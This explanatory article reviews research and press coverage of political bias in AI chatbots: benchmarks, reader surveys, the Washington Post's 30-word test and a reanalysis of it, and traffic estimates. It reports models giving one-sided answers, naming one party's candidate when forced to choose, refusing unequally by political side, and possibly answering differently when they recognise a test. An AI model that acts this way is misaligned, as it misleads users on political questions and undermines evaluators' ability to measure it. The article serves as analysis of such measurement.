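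Claude, Grok and Llama had system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the result. Claude's prompt included instructions on treating political views fairly, so some of its lead over GPT-5 may come from the prompt, although Gemini ranked first without one.

The test also covers mainly American politics and only single replies to short requests. It gives every topic the same weight, regardless of how much voters care about it.

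### A grader from the same company

Anthropic wrote the requests, trains Claude towards the ideal that the test measures, and used a Claude model to mark the replies. To address the objection that the test may therefore favour Claude, it released the requests and the grader's instructions so that others can rerun the test. It also repeated part of the marking with other graders. On a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 94 per cent of the time. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was only 85 per cent.

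These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of them. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two models could both miss a bias that a conservative or a socialist would easily notice.

GPT-5's and Claude's grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only said that the issue was complex and that people had different views, or in which one side got a clearly better argued answer. Claude failed such pairs, so Llama's 66 per cent depends partly on how strictly the grader treats evasive or weaker replies. Still, Claude ranked Gemini and Grok above both Claude models, which is hard to reconcile with strong favouritism towards its own models.

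### Scores from 2026

In May 2026 Phan and colleagues, who do not work for the companies they tested, applied Anthropic's grading instructions to newer models.

Claude had no lead in their results:

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
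| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

Grok's score is far below the 96 per cent that Anthropic gave Grok 4. Some of the fall may be real, but the two tests used different versions of Grok and may have used different requests and settings, so the numbers alone cannot show how much Grok changed.

Anthropic repeats its test in system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for the previous version, Mythos 5. The gain came from humorous stories that argue a political position and from requests to convince the user of something. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent.

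Small score differences between cards mean little. For the Claude Sonnet 5 card in June, Anthropic changed how the test handled replies partly in unusual formats, and the scores of older, unchanged models shifted slightly.

The highest scores so far date from October. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind these scores. It ran 36 pairs with a judge from outside Anthropic, and the judge passed Sonnet and Haiku on 34 to 36 of them. That is too few pairs to confirm a score of 99 per cent, because by the 3/n rule even a perfect 36 is compatible with a failure rate of about 8 per cent.

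A test can do little to distinguish good models from very good ones when models score 99 per cent on it. Developers can also train models to do well on this kind of test. Phan and colleagues trained a model to treat the two sides consistently, which raised its even-handedness from 82 to 98 per cent and cut its refusals from 4 per cent to zero. That is a real improvement if it carries over to other requests and other kinds of slant, but it might not, because a model can pass this test and still write about the two sides in different tones.

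### OpenAI's five slants

OpenAI published a different design in October 2025. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: charged liberal, mild liberal, neutral, mild conservative and charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

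Anthropic's grader compares two replies, whereas OpenAI's, a version of GPT-5, scores each reply on its own. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

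The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. These scores are not the share of replies that were biased. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

When the models did show bias, they mostly stated opinions as their own, covered only one side or escalated the user's language. Refusals, the main complaint in 2023, were rare. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mild questions but were less objective on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged room for improvement, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

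This admission suggests that the models go along with an angry liberal more readily than with an angry conservative. But the charged questions don't match exactly. The liberal question about the border mentions children dying and asks for an explanation of an injustice, while the conservative one asks why the government doesn't use the military. Some of the difference could come from this wording, since the conservative question invites a discussion of pros and cons.

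Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias and instead lists behaviours it wants to stop, such as acting as if ChatGPT had political opinions, though OpenAI also counts emphasis and omission as bias in its post. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition and adds that the more dimensions a test includes, the fewer models will pass.

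OpenAI's decision to leave out web search matters a great deal for election questions. In Anthropic's *election safeguards update*, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 per cent of questions about the US midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 did so for 95 per cent.

### Equal help and forced choices

A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when a user demands a choice. Before the November 2026 midterms, Convovo, a research and design studio, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report on the test.

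Grok named the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT named the Democrat in 97 per cent. Both shares were lower in districts where the other party dominates. Grok named the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts (65 per cent), and GPT named the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones (85 per cent).

Search results may have contributed to these choices. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of Grok's answers, and X in 41 per cent. The results from the 500 races are also not independent, because a model that consistently favours one party would choose it in nearly every race.

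OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This is reasonable for the app, where the model gets other instructions and most users do not forbid a balanced answer. Such requests also seem uncommon. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 per cent of US conversations with Claude. Neither point rules out the preference, which could still affect anyone who builds a voting guide on the API. Tests of equal help would not detect it, because they don't require the model to choose between the parties.

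### Refusals by political target

Refusing to write a poem is usually a fault because poems are harmless, but a model should refuse to produce disinformation for anyone. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) sent 13 models 2,200 requests for material that could be used in a disinformation campaign in Britain. Half involved false information about voting, and the rest involved invented stories about 50 members of parliament: 20 Labour, 20 Conservative and 10 from other parties, with equal numbers of men and women. Many of the requests asked for a tweet or an account biography from a "left-wing" or "right-wing" person, so the team could compare requests that differed in a single word.

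Most models complied with nearly every request. Only Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10 per cent of requests in any part of the test. All three were much more likely to refuse when the supposed writer was right-wing. They also refused more often when the target was a Labour MP rather than a Conservative, and a woman rather than a man, with the most refusals for female Labour MPs and the fewest for male Conservatives.

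Both party differences therefore put the right at a disadvantage, since right-wing writers got less help and Conservative politicians got less protection from invented stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the replies. In a sample of 100 replies that people had also labelled, about one in six of those it called refusals were not refusals. This fairly high error rate would produce the pattern only if the errors depended on the party or the writer's politics. The pattern is also limited to three models that are now old. GPT-4 was among the models that seldom refused.

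More recent work has measured refusals by country. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, sent 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. They sent each request in both directions, for example with an American user and a Chinese target and then the reverse. The overall refusal rates in the two directions differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, but such averages can hide a bias. The team therefore looked only at requests where the swap changed the outcome:

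bias = (b − c) / (b + c),

where b is the number of requests that the model began to refuse after the swap and c is the number that it stopped refusing. If 1,000 requests include 30 changes towards refusal and 20 away from it, the bias is 10/50 = 0.2, although the refusal rate has moved by only one point.

On this measure, the models showed more bias than chance would explain on requests that would shift power, but not on control requests that would not. The odds of refusal were about 17 per cent lower when the party losing power was on the American side and the user gained nothing. American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction, so the developer's nationality alone does not explain the bias.

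The developer's country matters more when the subject is domestic politics. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a political request about China than an identical one about a foreign or fictional country. They were especially likely to refuse requests that would help people organize, even for peaceful rallies in support of the government. A left-right score would not measure that restriction. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), two of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected the premise of a scenario for one country but not the other in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of matched pairs, compared with at most 2.8 per cent for the other models.

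*Polistemics* (2026) compares how models handle information about German parties. With good information, the scores for all parties were between 94 and 99 per cent. The gaps between parties grew when the information was vague, contradictory or missing. The largest gap occurred when information was missing, and Qwen scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the other parties. The gaps came mostly from poor handling of uncertainty and unfaithful summaries, and partiality contributed little.

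It now appears rare for a leading American model to write a poem for one side and refuse the other, as happened in 2023. GPT-5.5 refused 1 per cent of the requests in Phan and colleagues' test. If half the requests came from each side, it refused at most 2 per cent of either side's requests. That maximum is about 4 per cent for Mythos 5.1 but 20 per cent for Grok 4.3, so Grok could still be refusing one side much more often than the other. The rates are not broken down by politician, and a model could still refuse requests about one politician unusually often. The remaining differences in the leading models are mostly in tone, coverage and the response to charged language, which are harder to capture in a screenshot than a refusal.

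### Requests built from templates

Researchers composed the requests in all these tests, and real users may phrase things differently. IssueBench, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2026, takes its templates from chat logs to stay close to real use. In a template such as "Write an essay about X", the researchers replace X with a phrase for an issue that is either neutral or favours a side. They then measure the stance of the model's whole response. They combine many templates with many issues so that no single wording can decide the result.

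Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a Swedish study in which six models wrote just over 148,000 texts, covering 107 issues and 77 writing tasks. Most of the models came out near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tested whether using templates affects the result. The study extended IssueBench from writing help to requests for information and for the model's opinion, and compared three kinds of request: real ones from chat logs, templated ones, and ones that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real requests as examples. Real requests alone were too unevenly spread to use as a test. The logs contained only nine requests for writing help on immigration, three of which took a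 side.

Three people and three language models then ranked 120 sets of requests by how likely a real person was to have typed them. The people ranked the templated request first 24.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for the real one and 36.1 per cent for Claude's. The language models ranked the templated request first only 15.5 per cent of the time. That is a concern because a model that recognizes a test may answer differently than it would to a user. Chalkidis did not check whether this happens, since the models in this part of the study only judged requests and did not answer them.

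In the two models that Chalkidis tested, templated requests and Claude's requests produced systematically different measures of political lean, even with the same model, topic and user stance. The difference was clearest for neutral requests, where the templates exaggerated the model's lean in the direction suggested by the inserted text. For example, if that text mentions how severe climate change is, the model's essay will tend to accept that climate change is severe, and the researcher may record this as the model's own view.

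The study covers just six topics, and its human judges agreed only weakly about which requests seemed real. But researchers use neutral requests to measure a model's default leaning, so a distortion there is serious. Matched pairs offer some protection because a template's effect partly cancels out if both requests share it, but not if one side's version is unnatural. Chalkidis points out that IssueBench includes the position "climate change is good", which hardly anyone holds. A model that writes a weaker essay for that position than for its opposite may have seen very few good arguments for it.

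## Thirty policy questions judged by readers, a newspaper and other models

Studies of political bias in chatbots differ in who judges whether the replies are slanted. Anthropic and OpenAI used language models. In 2025 three political scientists asked members of the American public to judge replies to 30 policy questions. In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put what appears to be the same list to newer models and had a reporter sort the answers. A reanalysis on LessWrong, an online forum, then repeated the Post's test with fewer restrictions and used models as graders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in 80 per cent of its answers in the Post's test and in as few as 16 per cent in the reanalysis.

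### How readers rated the answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University put their questions to 24 models from eight companies. Hall thought that political quizzes do not resemble the way people use chatbots, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). The team therefore tried to ask what a typical user might ask, and added some questions that survey respondents suggested.

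The researchers then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. Grimmer told Fox Business in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that readers picked the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of any bias. The readers made 180,126 judgments, an average of 18 each.

A model's slant score is the average of the readers' judgments. If a verdict of Democratic slant counts as −1, no slant as 0 and Republican slant as +1, the calculation is

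slant = (R − D) / N,

where R and D are the numbers of judgments that found a Republican or a Democratic slant, and N is the total. Suppose 100 people judge a model's answers, and 30 see a Democratic slant, 13 a Republican slant and 57 none. The score is (13 − 30)/100 = −0.17, which is the average that OpenAI's o3 received. A score near zero is ambiguous, like a 5 on Timoneda's abortion scale, but the judgments also give the share of a model's answers that readers found biased, which helps to tell neutral answers from split verdicts.

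Showing answers in pairs makes differences easier to notice, but it can also affect the ratings. A mildly left-wing answer may seem neutral beside a strongly left-wing one. Since nearly all the models leaned the same way, the least slanted ones may have looked closer to the centre than they would have on their own.

### Results by party and developer

On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a weaker slant in those of seven companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as that of Google's models, and xAI's had the second strongest. Harrison adds that Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so some of the slants that Republicans and Democrats reported were presumably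 very small.

Readers saw o3 as left-leaning on 27 topics and neutral on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average score of −0.02 on a scale from −1 to +1. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports that readers saw no slant in its answers on 21 topics, a left-wing slant on six and a right-wing slant on three. These counts measure how consistent a slant is, not how strong, and o3's slant was very consistent but fairly mild on that scale.

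A finding of "no slant" on a topic can also miss a small slant. Each model received about 250 judgments per topic, so chance alone could move a score by about 0.08 in either direction.

The team repeated the survey in late summer 2025 with newer models. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Gemini was the only major model that readers did not find noticeably left-leaning, and that Grok was the furthest left. Republicans again saw the most slant, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models, so the result does not come only from conservatives' suspicion of technology companies.

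Grok's position is surprising because xAI's prompts had just moved many of its answers to the right in the *New York Times* replay. If Hall's team used an API that omitted those prompts, readers may have judged a different version of Grok from the one that answered people on X.

OpenAI responded to the first survey by saying that ChatGPT is designed to help people explore ideas, "not to push particular viewpoints", and that users can customize it. The researchers replied that they had measured how the default answers looked to users, whatever the company's motives, and warned that personalization could create echo chambers. Meta had been more open, acknowledging when it released Llama 4 that all leading models had "historically leaned left" on contested topics, which it blamed on their training data. Hall discloses paid work advising Meta on unrelated matters.

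### Asking for a neutral answer

One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered that it should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated it left-leaning. They rated an answer from Amazon's Nova fairly right-leaning.

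The team also told the models to be neutral. A Google model then gave strong arguments on both sides of the death penalty and concluded that "states remain divided on its use". Across the models, neutral answers used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. Readers found them less slanted and of higher quality. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

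Some of this improvement may come from tone alone. Adding "this requires careful consideration" to a left-wing argument could make it look more balanced without telling the reader anything about the other side. Researchers could test this by adding only cautious phrases to some answers and only opposing arguments to others, then comparing the ratings.

Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted higher for quality than other answers, including those that favoured their own side. Hall concludes that Americans do not want a chatbot that echoes their politics. That may be true, but readers rated both slant and quality, so someone who disliked an answer for another reason may have marked it as both biased and bad.

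### Accurate answers that look slanted

A survey of readers cannot show whether an answer is accurate. Hall told Harrison that users may see a factually wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. He suspected that even an "I'll just tell you facts" tone might come across as bias, and planned to test this on questions with clear facts.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results. They argue that most of their questions are about values and that readers from both parties saw a slant. The first argument works well for the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the policy. It works less well for tariffs, also on the list, because there is a lot of evidence about their economic effects. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a Democrat can recognize an answer as typical of the Democratic Party and also think it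 is correct. Agreement that an answer leans left therefore does not show that it is inaccurate.

Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained for truthfulness leaned left, which is some reason to expect accurate answers to look left-wing on certain topics. MIT News' *Some language reward models exhibit political bias* reports that this leaning seemed to grow with model size, though accuracy at best partly explains the lean.

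A chatbot can also avoid looking slanted by failing to answer. Free Systems reports that in February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and Gemini left the decision to the individual. That answer might score well in a survey that measured only slant. The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, quotes Westwood as calling political neutrality "a moving target", because perceptions of slant depend on the topic and the reader's own politics.

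Harrison reports that surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly. Language models would be a cheaper way to judge slant, but Hall says their ratings often differ from those of readers. He also objects to companies using their own models to judge their products, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

### The Post's 30-word answers

The Post tested six models with questions designed by researchers. These seem to be the questions Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used, since both sets have 30 questions, including ones on the death penalty and whether Russia is an ally. The Post limited each answer to 30 words and turned personalization off. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

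| Model | Left only | Both | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Each of the 30 answers counts for 3.3 percentage points, so the gap between Claude and Grok in the first column is one answer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is 22 answers.

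Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced", but of the two, only Gemini usually gave both sides. Grok gave only one side in 22 of its 30 answers, but 12 of those were left-wing and ten right-wing, so they nearly cancelled out. Subtracting the right-only answers from the left-only ones gives both models a net score of two answers to the left.

GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave only a right-wing answer on trans rights. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at the company intervened, because the answer matches Musk's public position. That is possible, since Musk had earlier promised to change Grok's answers, but one matching answer does not establish it.

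Arya's result is the hardest to explain, because it gave conservative answers to almost everything in the Brookings test. That test used multiple-choice quizzes and took place several months earlier, so either the format or a change in the model could explain the difference.

Google told the Post that Gemini is designed to give balanced responses that favour no ideology. Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. The Post's figures fit Google's statement better than Anthropic's, because all 13 of Claude's one-sided answers were left-wing. If left-wing and right-wing answers had been equally likely each time, the chance of all 13 being left-wing would be 1 in 8,192.

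Yet Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had both scored 90 per cent when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test of even-handedness. The two results are compatible because the test's matched requests usually specify which side to argue for, while the Post's questions left that choice to the model.

The Post's categories are also open to dispute. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Under the Post's categories, a model that simply opposed wars of conquest counted as giving a one-sided left-wing answer. The Decoder objects that some of the positions labelled right-wing conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

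### How the result became a headline

The 80 per cent figure spread quickly. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reported the Post's percentages in India on 24 June, the same day that the political scientist Ian Bremmer drew attention to them. It quoted Westwood's view that the tools were "not presenting a truly neutral representation" of nuanced debates, but did not mention that each answer was limited to 30 words. The Decoder's article also left out the limit. Hindi's University of Michigan notice, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), described the Post as testing whether chatbots gave balanced responses. The figures look less surprising given how little room the 30-word limit left for balance.

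Other summaries left out the differences between models. Racket News' *Humans, Unite* described the result as "heavy political bias" across several AI tools, including Grok, although Grok's left-only answers outnumbered its right-only ones by just two. It also quotes the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who mocked conservatives for being angry that the most advanced technology "has progressive views". He was on the other side of the argument but also made no distinction between models.

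In August 2026 the Houston radio station KTRH published *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left*. Of the 180 answers from all six models, 87 (48 per cent) gave only left-wing arguments, 79 gave both sides and 14 gave only right-wing arguments. Every model gave more left-only answers than right-only ones, but the headline is wrong if "usually" means most answers.

Unlike most viral screenshots, these stories gave results as a share of a total. But a reader who sees only "ChatGPT: 80 per cent left" knows roughly as little about how the answers were produced as someone looking at a cropped screenshot.

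### The test without the word limit

The reanalysis tested two of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Using the Post's instructions, it got results similar to the Post's, including a left-only share of 38.0 per cent for Claude. It then removed the restrictions in stages.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's original result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
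| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A word limit can make an answer more one-sided without changing the model's political leaning. A model with enough space might state one position, explain it and then give the other side's case, but in 30 words it may only state the first position. Without the limit, Claude gave fewer than half as many left-only answers.

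The other instructions told the models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, leave out details of the prompt and not give "the essay" a title. Removing the word limit had lowered GPT-5.5's left-only share by 18 points, and removing these instructions lowered it by another 28, although the split might have been different in another order. When the author tested the sentences separately, the one about the title seemed to matter more than the one about reading level. The word "essay" may have suggested a piece that argues for one side, but this explanation is tentative because the differences between individual sentences were within the margin of error.

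None of these instructions mentions politics, but together they raised GPT-5.5's left-only share from 34 to 80 per cent. The author objects that hardly any real users would write such a prompt, which is a good reason not to treat 80 per cent as the share of one-sided answers in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

This objection weakens the Post's individual percentages more than its comparison between models. Gemini had the same 30-word limit and still included both sides in 28 of its 30 answers, so balance was possible. Under that limit, some models gave only one side, and GPT-5.5 nearly always kept the left-wing argument. Someone who asks for a quick answer to a political question could get a similarly one-sided reply.

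### Which questions to leave out

The last step in the reanalysis removed questions its author considered fringe. It kept a question only if at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-wing answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-wing one. The question about military conquest failed this test because most Republicans do not want to conquer new territory.

There is a good case for such a rule, because rejecting a position that hardly any Republicans hold is poor evidence of bias against them. But the rule changes the result a lot. The last row of the table is based on 95 answers from each model. The percentages in the earlier rows are consistent with 150 answers, or five for each question, which suggests that the rule removed 11 of the 30 questions. On those 11, GPT-5.5 would have given only left-wing arguments about 65 per cent of the time, and Claude about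 25 per cent. All of Claude's remaining left-only answers were therefore to questions that the rule removed.

The 30 per cent threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, and a threshold of 20 or 40 per cent could keep a different set of questions. Party opinion also changes over time. The author points out that Republicans have become more favourable to tariffs under Trump, so a question could be fringe in one decade and widely disputed in the next. The rule would also remove a question whose left-wing answer is unpopular even among Democrats, although a model that endorsed that answer would clearly be slanted. Reporting the results for the removed questions separately would let readers judge whether they show bias.

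The rule does not correct for loaded wording. One of the Post's questions asked whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Many conservatives would say they support academic freedom too, so an answer in favour of it is weak evidence of a left-wing lean.

Claude gave no left-only answers in 95 responses, but this is limited evidence because the responses seem to cover only 19 questions. Repeating a question shows how stable an answer is, but not how the model would handle a new subject. If each question counts as one trial, the calculation behind the 3/n rule implies that Claude could still give left-only answers to up to about 15 per cent of new questions of the same kind.

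### How reliable the model graders were

The reanalysis used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to grade the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the Post's reporter on 178 of the 180 original labels. The reporter's labels were therefore easy to reproduce, and the dispute is mainly about the instructions and the choice of questions.

Longer answers were harder to grade. Claude Fable 5 agreed with only 85 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts, and most of the disagreements concerned answers written without the word limit. Claude Fable 5 sometimes counted an answer as giving both sides when it mentioned right-wing ideas but gave them little credit. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed the disputed cases and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol in 90 per cent of them. The author checked 20 of the disputes and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol in 19. On the final set of questions, which the headline claims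 are based on, the graders agreed on all 95 answers in one comparison.

These checks make a simple grading error unlikely. But the graders came from the same two companies as the models they graded, and one person did all the manual checks. That person had also argued that the Post's report gave Trump ammunition to pressure AI companies, and so had a preferred result. Hall found that models and readers often disagree about slant, so a panel of Democratic and Republican readers might not accept that a sentence or two about the other side makes an answer balanced.

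### Both sides, but still left of centre

The reanalysis also contains evidence that its lowest figures do not indicate neutrality. Its graders scored the same 95 answers from each model by stricter criteria, which covered the weight given to each side, the quality of the evidence, the framing and the final recommendation.

| Stricter measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Showed at least some preference for the left | 72.6% | 29.5% |
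| Did not give right-wing arguments substantive treatment | 21.1% | 0% |
| Left of centre overall | 67.4% | 15.8% |
| Solidly left overall | 10.5% | 0% |

By the simpler measure, 81.1 per cent of GPT-5.5's 95 answers included arguments from both sides, but 67.4 per cent were left of centre overall. At least 46 answers must therefore have included both sides and still been left of centre. An answer can set out the case for and against a policy and still lean to one side by describing one case as better supported or by ending with a recommendation.

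The Post's coding would count those 46 answers as balanced, while a reader could reasonably call them slanted. The two measures are much closer for Claude, because it declined to endorse either side's preference in 81.1 per cent of its answers. The author accepts that the Post found a real lean, but mainly disputes its size and the idea that the models usually ignore the right.

This also fits the readers' verdict in 2025 that OpenAI's models leaned left on most topics, but not very strongly. The results for Grok are harder to reconcile, because readers in 2025 put it furthest left, while the Post's reporter in 2026 found more right-only answers from Grok than from any other model. The Post tested a later version, so Grok may have changed, or readers' impressions may differ from the reporter's coding. Showing readers the Post's answers from Grok 4.3 would settle which explanation is right.

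A mild preference can also look extreme when a model isn't allowed to give a balanced answer. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT and Grok agreed in less than 10 per cent of races in Convovo's forced-choice test before the midterms. Under such a rule, a model that only slightly preferred one party's candidate would choose that party nearly every time, so the results show the direction of a preference better than its strength.

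### Default answers and users' own accounts

The Post turned personalization off, but many people use ChatGPT with its memory on. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested how much memory affects the answers. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five US states asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told whether memory was on.

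Two answers to the same question differ a little even with memory off, so the researchers used that difference as a baseline. Turning memory on for one of the answers widened the gap by only about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and think the change came from what the answers emphasized. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

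These results are preliminary, and an average could hide larger effects for people who often discuss politics with ChatGPT. They suggest that a test with memory off gives a reasonably accurate idea of the answers a typical user gets, at least on these election questions. What the user types can affect the answers far more than memory does, as Törnberg and Schimmel found when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

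## How often political slant appears in ordinary use

Measuring how often ordinary users get a politically slanted reply requires a sample of real conversations. A test made up of political questions cannot show this, because most people use chatbots mainly for other things. Companies hold most of the conversation data, but OpenAI has published an estimate based on its own, and academics have studied public chat logs and Grok's replies on X.

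### OpenAI's estimate

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. It used a version of GPT-5 to grade replies from what it called a representative sample of real traffic, by the same method as in its 500-question test. The company attributed the low rate partly to the model and partly to how rarely users make politically slanted requests.

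OpenAI did not disclose the size of the sample, its dates or how many of the requests were political. It is also unclear whether the sample included replies based on web searches, which the main test left out. The grader gives each reply a score rather than a yes or no, so the company presumably chose a threshold above which a reply counts as biased. It did not publish that threshold, and a higher one would produce a lower rate.

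By the 3/n rule, OpenAI would have needed a sample of about 30,000 replies to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of biased replies was below 0.01 per cent, even if the grader found none.

The grader can't have wrongly flagged many harmless replies. If it had flagged even one in 1,000 of them, the result would have been at least 0.1 per cent, ten times the published limit. But the low figure doesn't show that the grader detected most of the bias. If it missed half of the biased replies, the true rate would be twice the estimate. OpenAI did not report having people check the traffic results.

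### From a rate to a number of replies

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If each message got one reply, up to 250,000 replies a day, or 0.01 per cent, could have been biased without contradicting OpenAI's estimate.

Biased replies were rare for the 700 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. The average user sent about 26 messages a week and would have received a biased reply at most about once every seven and a half years.

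ChatGPT has grown since then. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive put it at 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026. CTV News quotes the company as saying that people use the technology "more deeply" as they gain confidence. If today's users each send only as many messages as in 2025, the same rate would allow about 440,000 biased replies a day. However, the rate is more than a year old, and newer models may do better or worse.

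### The political share of chatbot use

Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so a more useful figure is the limit for political replies alone:

highest possible rate among political replies = 0.01% / political share of all replies.

If 1 per cent of a chatbot's replies were political, at most 1 per cent of all its replies could be politically biased. In place of that assumed figure, Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the share of conversations that included political messages. Zu used language models to label users' messages in 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. Political messages appeared in 3.3 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a log of public ChatGPT services whose users agreed to release their data, 3.9 per cent on a site where people compare models, and 18.7 per cent in a collection of conversations that users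 published through share links.

WildChat is probably the best guide to private use of ChatGPT, although its users are not a random sample. Zu defines politics broadly enough to include help with government forms. Only 4.8 per cent of WildChat's political conversations were about elections and voting, and users expressed their own political position in only 8.2 per cent.

| Where the biased replies might be | Share of all conversations | Highest rate of bias that fits OpenAI's estimate |
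|---|---|---|
| All political conversations | 3.3% | 1 in 330 |
| Those in which the user takes a political position | 0.27% | 1 in 27 |
| Those about elections and voting | 0.16% | 1 in 16 |

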